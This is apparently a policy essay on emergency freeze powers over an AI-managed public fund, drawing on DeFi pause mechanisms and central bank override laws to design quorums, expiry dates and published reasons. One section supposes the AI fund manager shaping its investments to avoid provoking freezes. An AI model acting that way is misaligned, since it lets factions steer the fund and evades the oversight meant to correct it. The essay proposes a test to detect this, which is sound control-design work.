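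The flaw that mattered took years to show up. The software rounded some tiny amounts in the wrong direction, and on 3 November 2025 thieves exploited this to take more than $100 million across nine blockchain networks. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says the security firm found the problem in a related Balancer product in 2021 but could not tell then whether anyone could exploit it. The firm's 2022 review of the affected type of pool did not cover the flawed code. Attackers meanwhile became more sophisticated as the easier targets disappeared.

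The thieves did most of their damage in an older version of the pools, v5, whose pause switch had expired. ForkLog reports that the newer v6 pools avoided heavy losses because an automatic monitoring system suspended them. Rekt's *Balancer* puts that pause at about 20 minutes after the first alert. The attackers moved from pool to pool, so a working switch could have protected the v5 pools they had not yet reached. BlockSec says the inability to pause made the losses worse and gave copycats time to repeat the attack.

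The comparison between old and new pools does not isolate the effect of the expired switches, because v5 and v6 may have differed in other ways, such as how much money they held. But in a statement quoted by FXStreet (2025), Balancer said it could not stop the theft in many pools because their switches had expired. The lack of a working switch also led the operators of Berachain, one of the nine networks, to stop the entire network, including activity unrelated to Balancer.

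The danger from an AI fund manager is even less likely to fade with time. Its supplier will update the model and markets will change, so a system that has run well for five years can fail in its sixth. The power to freeze should therefore last as long as the fund has an AI manager. Legislators who want to reconsider that power every few years can require a vote on whether to change it, with the existing rules staying in force if the vote fails or never happens.

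### What resumes at expiry

So far, the same AI fund manager has resumed trading as soon as a freeze expired. That is the right default after a false alarm, because anything else would prolong the harm. After a real failure, resuming is safe only if somebody has fixed the fault.

Starting an earlier version of the AI system is a compromise that works only if the fault is new. The fault at Balancer was years old, and Knight Capital's engineers made matters worse by going back to the old code. An earlier version also has to work with the current portfolio and data, so the fund would need to keep one ready and test it regularly, much as it does with its fallback mode.

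Leaving the fund in fallback mode is safer still, but then the freeze expires only in name. The AI fund manager stays off and the fund keeps losing $1 billion a day, which is all a faction needs. Something similar can happen after the SEC suspends trading in an over-the-counter share. When the suspension ends, trading may be legal again, but there is hardly anyone to trade with, because brokers often cannot resume publishing prices until one of them has reviewed the company's information and filed it with the industry's regulator.

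*AgentCity* has a similar weakness. When its watchdog freezes the system, every adjudicator whom it has not flagged must agree to lift the freeze. One person on holiday could therefore block everything, so Ruan and Zhang limit the freeze to 72 hours by default. Restricted operation follows: nobody can start a new project, and existing projects can finish their current step but not go on to the next. This is meant to prevent an indefinite halt. In fact, once every project has finished its current step, nothing more can happen until the adjudicators act. The limit gives an orderly wind-down but not a restart. (The system is a design, and its tests are still to come.)

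A looser kind of restricted operation could be more useful to the fund. Suppose that at expiry the AI fund manager may make only a tenth of its usual volume of trades. If it is still failing, it loses $4.8 billion a day instead of $48 billion. Suppose also that the restriction costs $0.5 billion a day, half as much as a freeze. With a probability p that the fault is still there, the daily costs are:

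- full operation: p × $48 billion
- restricted operation: $0.5 billion + p × $4.8 billion
- a continued freeze: $1 billion

Full operation is cheapest when p is below about 1.2%, a continued freeze is cheapest when p is above about 10%, and restricted operation is cheapest in between. After keyholders have searched for a day or two without finding anything, p will often be in that middle range. A failed renewal vote would also be less dangerous, because a faction that blocked renewal could not return a broken system to full operation. However, the restriction must have its own expiry date, or the faction could impose half the cost of a freeze on the fund indefinitely.

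The keyholders should not be free to choose what happens when a freeze ends. *AgentCity* gives its adjudicators four options after a single agent is frozen: let it resume, let it resume with amended instructions, give the task to another agent, or abandon the project. If keyholders could amend the instructions of a public fund's AI manager, a faction could offer to end the freeze in exchange for a change of mandate that it could not get through the legislature. Replacing or abandoning the AI manager would turn a temporary order into a dismissal or a permanent shutdown. The rules should fix in advance what follows each kind of finding, and leave other decisions to the bodies that normally make them.

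Even a harmless restart of trading needs some care. In *AESP* (2026), a design for AI agents that make payments, a freeze immediately rejects every request waiting for approval, and a frozen agent stays frozen if its software restarts. The fund needs both features, because otherwise orders that the AI fund manager prepared before a three-day freeze would reach the market at outdated prices, and a routine reboot could end the freeze early. Other investors will also know when the freeze is due to expire and can buy or sell before the fund returns. Bringing the AI fund manager back gradually over several hours would make that less profitable and give the keyholders a chance to notice if the fault had returned.

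## Letting one party start a freeze and requiring several to continue it

A staged freeze lets one keyholder (the starter) order a short, narrow freeze alone, because someone must be able to act within minutes when a system is losing $2 billion an hour. The freeze ends automatically unless a quorum extends it. Deciding whether to keep the system off takes several people who check the evidence and don't all have the same interests. The quorum can also lift the freeze early and take away the starter's key.

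L2BEAT similarly wants blockchain networks to separate the power to pause from their councils' other duties. A council that verifies everything is bound to be slow, and time pressure makes its members less careful. Once somebody else has paused the network, the council can take the time it needs. L2BEAT would let the company that runs the network pause it, as long as the pause expires automatically after a reasonable period.

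The AI system's supplier or the fund's own risk staff would probably notice a failure first. But the supplier has a commercial reason to play down its own faults, and the risk staff may report to someone a minister appointed. It is safer to give the power to start a freeze to an independent keyholder whom the risk staff can call directly.

Some emergency responses already happen in stages. Elem and Talmon describe how a small board stopped several major tokens from leaving the Gnosis blockchain after the Balancer theft of November 2025. A month later, Gnosis users approved a software change that recovered $9.4 million. Liqwid similarly has both a one-signature switch and a group of guardians whose pause takes four signatures. Elem and Talmon think protocols make a mistake when they use a general vote to stop a theft, because a few signers are better suited to that job.

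### Optimism's deputy pauser

Optimism has one of the most complete working versions. Its security council has 13 members and needs 10 signatures to act. Optimism's *Security Council Safe* gives the reason for adding a deputy, which is that nobody can expect the council to react quickly in an emergency. The foundation behind the project therefore holds a key that can pause withdrawals without any council signature. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* sets these limits:

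- The deputy can start a pause but cannot lift one.
- A pause ends after three months.
- Once a pause has expired, nobody can order another until the council resets the mechanism.
- The council can lift a pause at any time and can revoke the deputy's role.

L2BEAT gives the maximum as six months because the deputy can pause a single network and then, shortly before that pause runs out, pause every network that shares the system. Lifting a pause early also automatically resets the mechanism, so a hostile deputy could order another pause straight away unless the council also revoked the deputy's role.

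Pauses had no end date until an upgrade planned for July 2025. In *Upgrade 16 Proposal*, Kelvin, an engineer at the developer OP Labs, explains that a quarter of the council could previously have kept a pause going for ever by refusing to lift it. After the change, an indefinite pause needs approval from at least three quarters of the council. *The Stages Framework*, L2BEAT's rating criteria, requires the same share before anyone can block withdrawals indefinitely.

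Optimism's *DeputyPauseModule* requires a key that can only pause, and the pause must be possible within 30 minutes of the decision to use it. The module's design relies on everyone involved knowing which events justify a pause, but in the discussion of *Upgrade Proposal #13*, some Optimism voters asked whether a $1,000 theft would be enough or whether it would take $1 million. Whoever starts a freeze of the fund has to decide alone and quickly, so the fund should write down the triggers in advance, such as an unexplained loss of a given size within an hour.

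### ZKsync's short and long freezes

ZKsync, another network built on Ethereum, uses two quorums instead of a single key. Under ZK Nation's *Schedule 3*, three of the council's eight members can order a 12-hour "soft freeze". It takes six to order a seven-day "hard freeze" or to lift either kind early. Six members can also set the soft-freeze threshold anywhere from one to six, so they could let one member order one alone.

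The council's software makes a second short freeze harder to order than the first. In an older version for 12 members, each short freeze raises the requirement from three signatures to nine, where it stays until nine members lower it. For eight members, the equivalent of nine signatures is six. Anyone can read the older version on Etherscan, a site for inspecting blockchain programs.

Voters reduced the ZKsync Security Council from 12 members to eight in April 2026. The council had proposed the cut because the network needed fewer upgrades and because potential customers, particularly banks, preferred firms to individuals as members (ZKsync Security Council, 2026). Member firms are still committed to responding within six hours, half the length of a short freeze.

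When the proposal went from 12 members to eight, it scaled down most thresholds in proportion but still required three signatures for a short freeze, which gave small groups more power. A long freeze used to need nine members, so three could not block it. Now that it needs six of eight, three members can start a short freeze, stop the others from lifting it and block a longer one. The illustrative fund's governing party has exactly three keyholders, so the fund should not copy these thresholds. It needs a quorum of four and a starter from outside the party.

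### A failure of the fund, hour by hour

Suppose the keyholder appointed by the national auditor can start a freeze alone, stopping all new trades for up to three days, twice a year. Payments to citizens, settlements and margin calls continue during the freeze. Four of the seven keyholders can extend the freeze or lift it, but they take about a day to act, as Arbitrum's council does.

| Time | What happens | Total loss |
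|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The AI fund manager misreads a data feed and starts selling shares too cheaply | $0 |
| Monday 09:15 | The custodian bank reports the odd prices to the starter and the council | $0.5 billion |
| Monday 09:45 | The starter freezes the fund, and staff begin fallback mode | $1.5 billion |
| Monday 21:45 | Engineers trace the fault | $2 billion |
| Tuesday 09:15 | A fourth keyholder signs, extending the freeze by three days | $2.5 billion |
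| Thursday 09:45 | Engineers finish the repair | $4.5 billion |
| Friday 09:45 | The council has checked the repair and lifts the freeze | $5.5 billion |

If no single party had been able to start a freeze, trading would have continued until Tuesday morning and cost the fund $48.5 billion. The council still takes a day to check in the staged design, but that day costs the fund $1 billion instead of $48 billion.

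The first stage has to last much longer than the council usually takes to sign. If response times follow the earlier pattern and four signatures take 24 hours on average, the council misses a one-day deadline 43% of the time and a three-day deadline 0.3% of the time. Lido, a protocol that pools customers' ether to earn rewards, reasoned similarly. According to *CircuitBreaker*, Lido's emergency pause lasts 21 days, enough for two consecutive votes (about ten days), a compulsory four-day delay and a week for analysis and coordination.

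Three days may still be too short if the governing party's keyholders refuse to extend the freeze. The other four must then all sign, and they do so within three days only 65% of the time. In the other 35%, the freeze expires while the AI fund manager is still broken.

Letting any keyholder start a freeze would almost guarantee a quick response to a real failure, but it would also cause more needless freezes. Lido's *Deposit Security Module* describes this approach for one function. A single committee member can stop new deposits, so one honest member can protect customers even if most of the committee is colluding. In the fund, if each keyholder wrongly acts on 5% of 20 false alarms a year, seven possible starters would order about six needless freezes a year, compared with one for a single starter. If each freeze lasted a day, the extra five would cost $5 billion, while the faster response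 would save only about $0.7 billion. The governing party would also have three starters of its own.

### When a single key pays for itself

Two three-day freezes a year can cost the fund at most $6 billion. The single key saves $2.35 billion a year over a council that takes a day to act. If *x* is the chance that the starter fully abuses both freezes in a given year, the key pays for itself as long as

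*x* × $6 billion < $2.35 billion,

which means that *x* must be below about 39%. If the council could always lift an abusive freeze within a day, two of them would cost at most $2 billion. That is less than the saving, so the key would be worth having even if the starter abused both freezes every year.

But the council may be unable to lift a freeze that quickly. If the governing party supports the freeze, all four other keyholders must sign to reach a quorum of four. The fund could instead let any three keyholders lift a freeze, provided at least one comes from outside the party. In the table, each of the four other keyholders is assumed to have a 70% chance of signing on any day, and the council is assumed to decide at the end of each day.

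| Who can lift the freeze early | Average length of an abusive freeze | Cost of two a year | Key pays for itself if the chance of abuse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 days | $6 billion | 39% |
| Any four keyholders | 2.3 days | $4.7 billion | 50% |
| Any three, with at least one outside the party | 1.5 days | $2.9 billion | 80% |
| A council that always acts within a day | 1 day | $2 billion | no limit |

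The easier rule for lifting a freeze gives the party no extra power to restart a failing AI fund manager, because the party needs one outside signature either way.

These figures assume that the party who can start a freeze is never absent and never makes a mistake. Dropping that assumption reduces the saving to about $0.65 billion a year. The break-even chance of abuse then falls from 39% to 11% if freezes last three days, or to about a third if the council always lifts them after one day.

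A fund whose council acts within 90 minutes would do better without a starter. Adding even a perfect starter would save only $0.1 billion a year, and a 2% chance of it abusing two three-day freezes would cancel that saving.

### Repeated freezes

ZKsync's designers had trouble preventing repeated freezes. In the first version that OpenZeppelin (2024) audited, the council had to wait three days before repeating a short freeze and two weeks before repeating a long one. After the designers removed these waiting periods, OpenZeppelin found that a malicious or hijacked council could keep the network frozen by ordering one freeze after another. Under the revised rules, the council can order one short freeze and one long one, but no more until the network's software has been changed through an emergency upgrade. Such an upgrade needs approval from six council members, five members of a separate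 group of guardians and three signers from ZKsync's foundation.

If the fund's keyholders could regain the power to freeze it only by changing its AI manager, they would have an incentive to change the manager even when it didn't need changing.

A cooling-off period is simpler but doesn't limit abuse enough by itself. With 30 days between three-day freezes, a starter could still order about 11 a year, at a cost of $33 billion. The fund would also depend on its slow council during each 30-day wait. If failures are equally likely at any time, each wait adds about $0.2 billion to the expected loss. The added loss is probably higher, because a partly repaired fault is likely to return soon after a restart.

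Removing a holder's power to start a freeze after one use gives stronger protection. At Lido, a committee that pauses part of the protocol can't pause that part again until a full vote restores its power. Lido also removes the power from any committee that fails to confirm at least once a year that it is still active. Waiting for a vote would leave a dangerous gap in the fund's protection, so the power should pass immediately to a successor appointed by a different body. A faction might then start its own freeze if the successor belonged to it, so the list of successors should exclude the governing party's appointees.

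An annual limit on freezes can leave the fund exposed even if no faction uses them up on purpose. An honest starter who faces 20 false alarms a year, with a 5% chance of wrongly acting on each, will use up both freezes in about one year in four. An attacker could also stage two false alarms and attack once the starter has used both freezes. The break-even calculation leaves out this risk because it assumes that the starter can still order a freeze when a real failure comes. A third freeze should therefore be possible but harder to order, as at ZKsync, perhaps by requiring a second signature. Two people acting together could then exceed the $6 billion ceiling.

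The fund also has to stop the party that starts a freeze from extending it by splitting it into separate orders, which is how Optimism's maximum pause can be doubled. That party could freeze the fund's shares for three days, then its bonds for another three. Every freeze should count towards the same limit, however little of the fund it covers.

### Freezes timed for a payment or a vote

Keeping freezes short does not help when all the harm falls on one day. If a freeze could stop the monthly dividend, a party with the power to start one could do so the day before the dividend was due and frighten every household that depended on it. The cash reserve in the fund's fallback mode prevents this. A $7 trillion fund would need a reserve of $29 billion to cover a month's payments. If that cash earned three percentage points less than the fund's other investments, the reserve would cost about $0.9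 billion a year, even if nobody ever abused a freeze.

The party that starts a freeze could also time it to stop the fund from voting at a shareholder meeting. The freeze it can start alone should therefore not block voting. Staff should take over voting from the AI fund manager and follow a policy the fund has already published. They would have less information than the AI and might handle unexpected proposals badly, but a faction could no longer time a freeze to keep the fund from voting.

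An election is harder to protect, because a freeze can alarm voters even if their payments arrive. The fund could ban single-key freezes in the two weeks before a vote. If the single key saves $2.35 billion a year, giving it up for two weeks would cost only about $90 million on average. But attackers would then know when the fund was weakest. A better rule would require a second signature during those weeks from a keyholder whom the opposition appointed. If getting that signature took half an hour during a real failure, the fund would lose another $1 billion.

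### False alarms that rush the council

A fake emergency puts less pressure on the council in a staged freeze, because trading has already stopped. The pressure returns as the deadline approaches, and an attacker could save the most alarming forged evidence for the final hours.

The danger then depends on what the council can approve. If its members can only extend or lift the freeze, an attacker who fakes an emergency might trick them into extending it, at a cost of $1 billion a day. If they can also change the AI fund manager, the attacker might get them to install a harmful update. ZKsync accepts this risk by allowing emergency upgrades during a freeze, though all three bodies must approve them. The fund should leave repairs to its normal approval process, even though each extra day this takes costs another $1 billion.

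Genuine evidence might also mislead the council into lifting a freeze too soon. Keyholders should have to see the results of tests on the repaired system before they vote to lift it. In the example above, this requirement accounts for the last day of the freeze.

The starter remains easier to fool than the council, because someone who wants to trade against the frozen fund has to deceive only one person. Even a quick reversal may come too late to stop them from profiting. Requiring the starter to confirm each alarm with a second source, such as the custodian bank, would make this harder, but a ten-minute check would cost the fund about $0.3 billion in a real failure.

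### A council that never meets

Scroll once let a small group pause its network with no time limit, and only a majority of the security council could end the pause. If the council had stopped working, customers could have lost access to their money indefinitely. *Stage 1 requirements update*, a post on L2BEAT's forum, proposed ruling this out with a "walkaway test", which requires a network to remain safe even if its council never acts again.

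*Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update* objected that networks should have to meet this standard only at a later, more automated stage. That objection is reasonable for networks that rely on people while their software matures, but a public fund will always depend on its keyholders. A government could also deliberately disable the council by leaving seats empty.

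Scroll's remedy was to require a wait between pauses and let a minority of the council end a pause at any time, as it announced in *Proposal*, a forum post about its Feynman upgrade. If the fund let any minority end a freeze, the governing party could restart a failing AI fund manager, so at least one of the required signatures should come from outside that party.

The rules must specify what happens at the deadline if nobody acts. Optimism's pause ends automatically, and after that nobody can pause the network again without the council. At ZKsync, anyone can end a freeze once its time is up, so the council cannot prolong it by doing nothing. These defaults are good protection against abuse, but in the fund they could return a broken AI fund manager to full operation, at a cost of $48 billion a day.

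Restricting the fund to a tenth of its usual trading volume would reduce that to $5.3 billion a day. Suppose the fund applies this restriction for three days whenever the council misses its deadline, at a cost of $0.5 billion a day if the alarm was false. A faction could then add $1.5 billion to the cost of each abusive freeze by keeping the council from meeting. Two such freezes a year would cost $9 billion instead of $6 billion, and the break-even chance of abuse would fall from 39% to 26%.

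Even a tenth of normal trading is too much if engineers have already found a serious fault, so the rules could keep the AI fund manager off until the engineers report a repair. That would give a faction a reason to invent a fault, so the engineers should have to describe any fault in enough detail for outsiders to check.

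## Public justification as a condition of freezing

If a fault is harder to invent when outsiders can check the description, keyholders should have to publish their reasons for every freeze. The fund could enforce this by ending a freeze unless a signatory publishes reasons by a deadline. Any signatory should be able to publish them, or a faction could end a justified freeze by withholding the reasons until the deadline passed.

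### What to publish, and when

A useful statement of reasons covers:

- the facts that triggered the freeze, in enough detail to check
- the written rule that the keyholders relied on
- which transactions the freeze stops, and when it ends
- the milder steps they considered, such as freezing only one type of asset, and why they rejected them
- how each keyholder voted

Keyholders can't write all this while the fund is losing $2 billion an hour. But if they explain themselves only after the freeze has ended, their reasons cannot help anyone shorten it. The fund could therefore ask for the statement in parts:

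| Deadline | What the keyholders publish |
|---|---|
| With the order | The rule, the scope and the expiry time, on a prepared form |
| Within 24 hours | The facts, the rejected alternatives and any dissenting statements |
| With each renewal | What the checks have found since the last statement |
| After the freeze ends | Every keyholder's vote |

The votes come last to protect keyholders from bribery and threats.

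Keyholders may agree to freeze the fund without agreeing why. Suppose two sign because they suspect a faulty data feed and two because they suspect theft. The order has four signatures, but each reason has only two supporters. That is acceptable in the first few hours, when nobody knows what is wrong. Renewing the freeze should require four keyholders to endorse the same reason. Otherwise the governing party's three keyholders could reach four by adding the signature of someone with an unrelated worry.

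Keyholders who vote against a freeze after a serious alarm should also explain their votes, because a politically motivated refusal can do far more harm than an abusive freeze.

### Lohmann's model of a costly override

Requiring public reasons for a freeze makes freezing harder, and the right amount of difficulty can deter trivial freezes without preventing serious ones. The political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled this kind of deterrent for central banks in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, because this lowers the inflation the public expects. The government can override the banker, but only by accepting a fixed penalty, c.

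A simplified version, which leaves out how the public forms its expectations, shows how this works. When an economic shock of size x hits, the government wants policy to respond by g × x, and the bank prefers a smaller response, b × x. If the government's loss is the square of the gap between them, an override is worthwhile when

(g − b)² × x² > c, which means x > √c / (g − b).

With g = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the government would override the bank only in shocks larger than 2. In a shock of 4, the government wants a response of 4 and the bank wants 2. The bank knows that insisting on 2 would bring an override, so it chooses 3, the smallest response at which an override isn't worthwhile. The government therefore gets a stronger response in a crisis without overriding the bank.

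In Lohmann's model, this arrangement works better than a fully independent bank. Mihov and Sibert (2002) object in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* that, for this result to hold, the government must set both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override precisely, which they find implausible.

How much honest keyholders dislike explaining a freeze also matters for the fund. Suppose they dislike it as much as they would dislike the fund losing $1 billion. They freeze the fund only when p × $48 billion exceeds $2 billion, so their threshold rises from about 2% to about 4%, which does little harm. If they dislike it as much as a $10 billion loss, the threshold rises to 23%. They would leave the AI fund manager running at a 20% chance of failure, which costs the fund $9.6 billion a day on average, when a freeze would cost $1 billion.

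It is therefore better to require little public justification to start a freeze and much more to renew it. After a day of checks, honest keyholders have often found the fault. Renewing the freeze then saves $47 billion a day, so they will renew it even if they dislike explaining themselves as much as losing $10 billion. A faction that invented a fault will have no evidence of it to present on the second day.

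### When supporters welcome the freeze

Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that the political penalty for an override comes from audiences that can act against the government. Voters can remove the government, investors can move their money abroad, and unions can demand higher wages because they expect inflation.

But some audiences may approve. Let G be what a faction gains from the freeze itself, A what it loses among people who object, and R what it gains among supporters who like to see the fund frozen. The faction goes ahead when

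G > A − R.

If R is larger than A, publicity encourages the freeze. This could easily happen when a new government freezes the fund over its shares in arms manufacturers, because the government's voters may have wanted that.

Australia has an audience of this kind. Its government can override the central bank, and the Greens, a minor party, pressed it to use that power to force interest rates down. In their dissenting report on a bill to abolish the power, the Greens called it a protection for mortgage holders and renters, and accused the treasurer of wanting to lose it so that nobody could blame him for higher rents and mortgage payments. The government never forced a cut, so one party's support was not enough to make an override attractive.

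Audiences also differ in how well they can judge an excuse. Lohmann points out that a mass electorate can impose the heaviest penalty but rarely follows the details, so it may punish a justified decision as severely as an unjustified one. Specialists can tell the difference but are too few to swing an election. Lohmann therefore proposes combining several audiences that each see different parts of an institution's work.

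Households would notice a frightening headline about their dividend, and auditors could check whether the trading records support it. The fund's lenders and trading partners may be the most useful audience for a public justification, because they can demand better terms from a badly run fund whichever party benefits from the freeze. None of these groups can reliably stop a popular government, so public justification cannot replace the quorum or the expiry date.

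### Britain's power over the Bank of England

Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 (*Reserve powers*) lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy. The Treasury must first consult the Bank's governor and be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require the order. The order suspends the Bank's usual objectives, chiefly stable prices, while it lasts.

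The Treasury must then lay the order before Parliament. The order lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days, and it ends after three months even if they do.

The 28 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or suspended between sessions, or when either House takes a break of more than four days. An order made just before a six-week summer break could therefore last ten weeks without a vote. The count also stops during an election campaign, when a government has most reason to misuse such a power. The three-month limit keeps running, but nothing in the section forbids a new order on the same facts. A fund that copied this rule could lose $70 billion before legislators had to vote, so its deadlines should run in calendar days, with a duty to recall the legislature.

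Section 19 doesn't require the Treasury to publish its reasons. Ministers would presumably have to give some to win the votes, but a government with a secure majority could keep them vague. The section also doesn't define "extreme circumstances". Mihov and Sibert doubt that anyone could define them precisely, and warn that an opportunistic government could use the power in milder circumstances. The fund's written triggers could be more precise than section 19.

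### Australia's power over the Reserve Bank

Australia relies on published reasons instead of a vote. The government's power to overrule the central bank stems from a dispute in the early 1930s, when Treasurer Ted Theodore wanted to spend more but the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government the money. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Views on the bill* recounts that the government could not overrule the bank.

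Section 11 of the current law, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (2025), provides one. It applies when the government and one of the bank's boards disagree about whether a policy is best for the Australian people:

1. The treasurer and the board try to reach agreement.
2. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its position.
3. The treasurer may ask the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, to impose a policy by order.
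4. The treasurer tells the board that the government accepts responsibility for that policy.
5. Within 15 sitting days, the treasurer puts the order, the government's statement and the board's statement before each House of Parliament.

The original text in the Federal Register of Legislation (1959) already required all three documents. The Citizens Party, a minor party, quotes William Spooner, a minister who defended the power at the time, as saying that the government should disagree with the bank only before Parliament, "so that all may see the effect of it".

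The board's statement is the most useful part for a fund to copy. A government can write a persuasive account of almost any decision, but this is harder when an informed opponent's version appears beside it. Keyholders who vote against a freeze and the engineers who run the AI fund manager should therefore have the right to publish a dissent alongside the majority's reasons. The engineers have an interest in defending their system, but they know best whether the facts in the majority's account are right.

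The rest suits a freeze less well. The order has no fixed end date and does not need Parliament's approval. Fifteen sitting days can easily stretch over two months, and a frozen fund would lose about $60 billion in that time before anyone saw the reasons.

### The attempt to repeal it

In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank recommended abolishing the government's power to override the bank. It argued that no government had ever used the power but that one might threaten to. Treasury officials added that the United States, Japan and Sweden manage without such a power. The bill of November 2023 would have removed the override for monetary policy, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Introduction*.

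Former Reserve Bank of Australia governors Ian Macfarlane and Bernie Fraser and former treasurer Peter Costello wanted to keep the government's power to overrule the bank, according to AAP's *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay*. In the dissenting report by senators from the Coalition, then the conservative opposition, Macfarlane said that the process is so politically demanding that governments would use it only in rare and extreme cases. He also feared that without the power, a government in a crisis would rush through a worse law. Costello thought the new law might lack the duty to put both the government's and the bank's positions before Parliament.

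The review's panel replied that Parliament could always legislate, and that this was better than leaving the decision to ministers. That is reasonable for interest rates, which a bank usually changes only a few times a year, but legislation would be too slow to help a fund that was losing $2 billion an hour.

Johnston reports in *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* that the Labor government agreed to keep the override in a deal with the Greens in November 2024. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) repealed only subsection 11(1) and put the boards' duty to keep the government informed in a new section 11A. Subsections 11(2) to 11(7), which contain the override, remain in force. Accounts that say Australia abolished the power are based on the 2023 bill, not the final act.

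The new law also says that no one, including the government, may direct members of the monetary policy board unless a law provides otherwise. The government may still try to persuade them, but to give them an order it must use section 11 and publish its reasons.

### Why governments have not used these powers

No Australian government has used section 11. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) counts four powers to direct the Bank of England, including section 19, and reports that the Treasury had never used any of them.

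Supporters of section 11 take this as evidence that it deters abuse. Macfarlane and Costello both think the duty to publish reasons has discouraged governments from using it. Having worked under the arrangement, they would have seen the temptation at first hand, but they were also defending it. Their explanation is plausible, but governments might have avoided overriding the bank even without the duty, because markets would probably have reacted badly.

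The same deterrent may have discouraged legitimate use. When the financial crisis began in the autumn of 2007, Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, was deeply frustrated because he wanted the Bank to lend more to the banking system. He never gave it a formal direction, though Section 19 might not have covered a dispute about emergency lending. Parliament later gave the Treasury another power, with specific triggers, for threats to financial stability, which suggests legislators found the older powers hard to use in a crisis.

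In Australia, there may have been nothing to deter, because Macfarlane expects a conflict serious enough for section 11 only once or twice a century. If such conflicts arise at random, the chance of having none in the roughly 66 years since the law took effect is 52% at a rate of one a century and 27% at two.

Or the threat may have worked in private. In Lohmann's model, the bank always gives way just enough to avoid an override, so there would be no overrides even if the government were influencing every major decision. Macfarlane said senior officials talked about section 11 a lot and that it was "definitely on people's minds". He also thought it protected the bank from day-to-day meddling. Michele Bullock, the current governor, told senators she did not believe the section affected how the board worked.

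Abolishing a formal power wouldn't end private pressure. Salib and Skinner describe how American presidents from Lyndon Johnson to Donald Trump pressured the Federal Reserve, although the US Treasury has no legal power to override the Fed's monetary policy. They suggest that a narrow, public power might protect a central bank better than none. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, warned senators that repeal could lead ministers to pressure board members in private.

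The record is not enough to show which explanation is right. It is a poor guide to the fund anyway, because a central bank override is meant for a once-in-a-generation conflict, while honest keyholders may need to freeze the fund every year. It would be worrying if seven keyholders facing 20 serious alarms a year never ordered a freeze.

### Threats that never become freezes

The fund could give way to private threats much as the bank does in Lohmann's model. Suppose the fund would gain $300 million by selling its stake in a company whose owner finances the governing party. If the AI manager expects a 50% chance that the sale will provoke a one-day freeze costing $1 billion, the expected cost is $500 million. A system that maximises the fund's returns would keep the shares. The faction threatening the freeze would get what it wanted without publishing a justification, because no freeze would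 take place.

The mandate should therefore tell the AI fund manager to ignore the risk of a freeze when it chooses investments. Engineers could test this by running two copies on the same data, giving only one of them news about the keyholders and the government, and comparing their trades. Some differences would be acceptable because political news also affects share prices, but the copy that receives the news should not consistently hold on to shares in the party's donors when the other copy sells them.

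The fund's staff could also give in to a minister's phone call and adjust the system's settings. A rule like Australia's would forbid them to take orders from officials except through a published freeze or a change of mandate. The fund could also publish a log of its contacts with ministers. Neither measure would prevent an unrecorded conversation, but staff could cite both when refusing a request.

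### Reasons as pretexts

A faction can lie about why it wants a freeze, but at a 2% threshold it hardly needs to, because a complex AI system will usually have some real anomaly that the faction can cite.

Giving public reasons for a freeze still limits what keyholders can do later. The US government changed its justification for its measures against Anthropic during the lawsuit. It never published its June 2026 order, so outsiders had even less to check. If keyholders can defend a freeze only on the grounds they gave within the first 24 hours, they cannot search for better ones afterwards. New evidence could support renewing the freeze, but could not be used to justify the original order.

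Specific claims are also riskier to invent. If the keyholders say that the fund sold $3 billion of shares at 8% below the market price between 9:00 and 9:15, the custodian bank's records will show whether it did, but nobody can disprove "concerns about stability". The rules should reject statements that contain no checkable facts.

The statements would also let anyone check from the keyholders' voting record whether they had treated similar anomalies alike. If alarms are spread evenly over the year and keyholders respond to them honestly, the chance that two freezes both fall in the fortnight before an election is about 1 in 680. Two such freezes would justify asking why similar alarms in other months did not lead to a freeze, but they would not prove abuse, because attackers might also choose that fortnight.

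### Reasons that move markets or expose a weakness

Publishing the reasons for a freeze can hurt the fund. Traders who learn which assets the fund was selling when it was frozen can sell first. On a $7 trillion portfolio, a fall of 0.01% is a loss of $700 million, as much as 17 hours of freezing would cost. A detailed description of a security flaw could also help an attacker exploit it before engineers repair it.

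Silence would not prevent these losses, because other investors would soon notice that such a large fund had stopped trading. Rumours might then do more damage than a short official statement. The order could leave out which shares the AI fund manager had sold and say only that it had sold them far below the market price.

The full reasons could stay sealed for a fixed time. To make any later rewriting detectable, the keyholders could add a long random number to the reasons and run both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. They would publish the code with the public statement due within 24 hours. When they later released the reasons and the number, anyone could repeat the calculation and check that it gave the same code, since changing even one word would give a different one. The random number would prevent outsiders from using the code to test guesses about the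 sealed reasons.

The code proves that the text is unchanged, but not that it is true. The keyholders might also refuse to release it, so the national auditor and the opposition's keyholder should each hold a copy and be required to publish it on the due date. Each extra copy makes a leak somewhat more likely, but if there were only one, a government could suppress the text by pressuring one person.

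Central banks already release some information immediately and some much later. Mihov and Sibert note that the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the Federal Reserve publish how individual members voted. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings only after about five years. That delay would be too long for the fund, because a government with a four-year term could be out of office before voters learned why its keyholders had ordered a freeze.

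A better delay would be 30 days from the order or seven days from the repair, whichever came first. The keyholders should not be able to extend it, since they could then hide their reasons indefinitely. If other investors used the same AI system and had not yet fixed the flaw, the fund could withhold the technical method of attack and release the rest.

Even 30 days is too long just before an election. A faction could freeze the fund two weeks before the vote, frighten households with a vague summary and reveal its weak evidence only after the result was known. For a freeze this close to an election, the auditor and the opposition's keyholder should read the sealed reasons within a day and state publicly whether those reasons support the summary. The opposition has a motive to reject the summary, so the auditor's answer would be more credible.

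## Independent review of a freeze

An auditor can compare the sealed reasons with the public summary to check whether the keyholders described their reasons honestly. Someone must also judge whether those reasons justified a freeze, and the auditor is a poor choice for this if they chose one of the keyholders.

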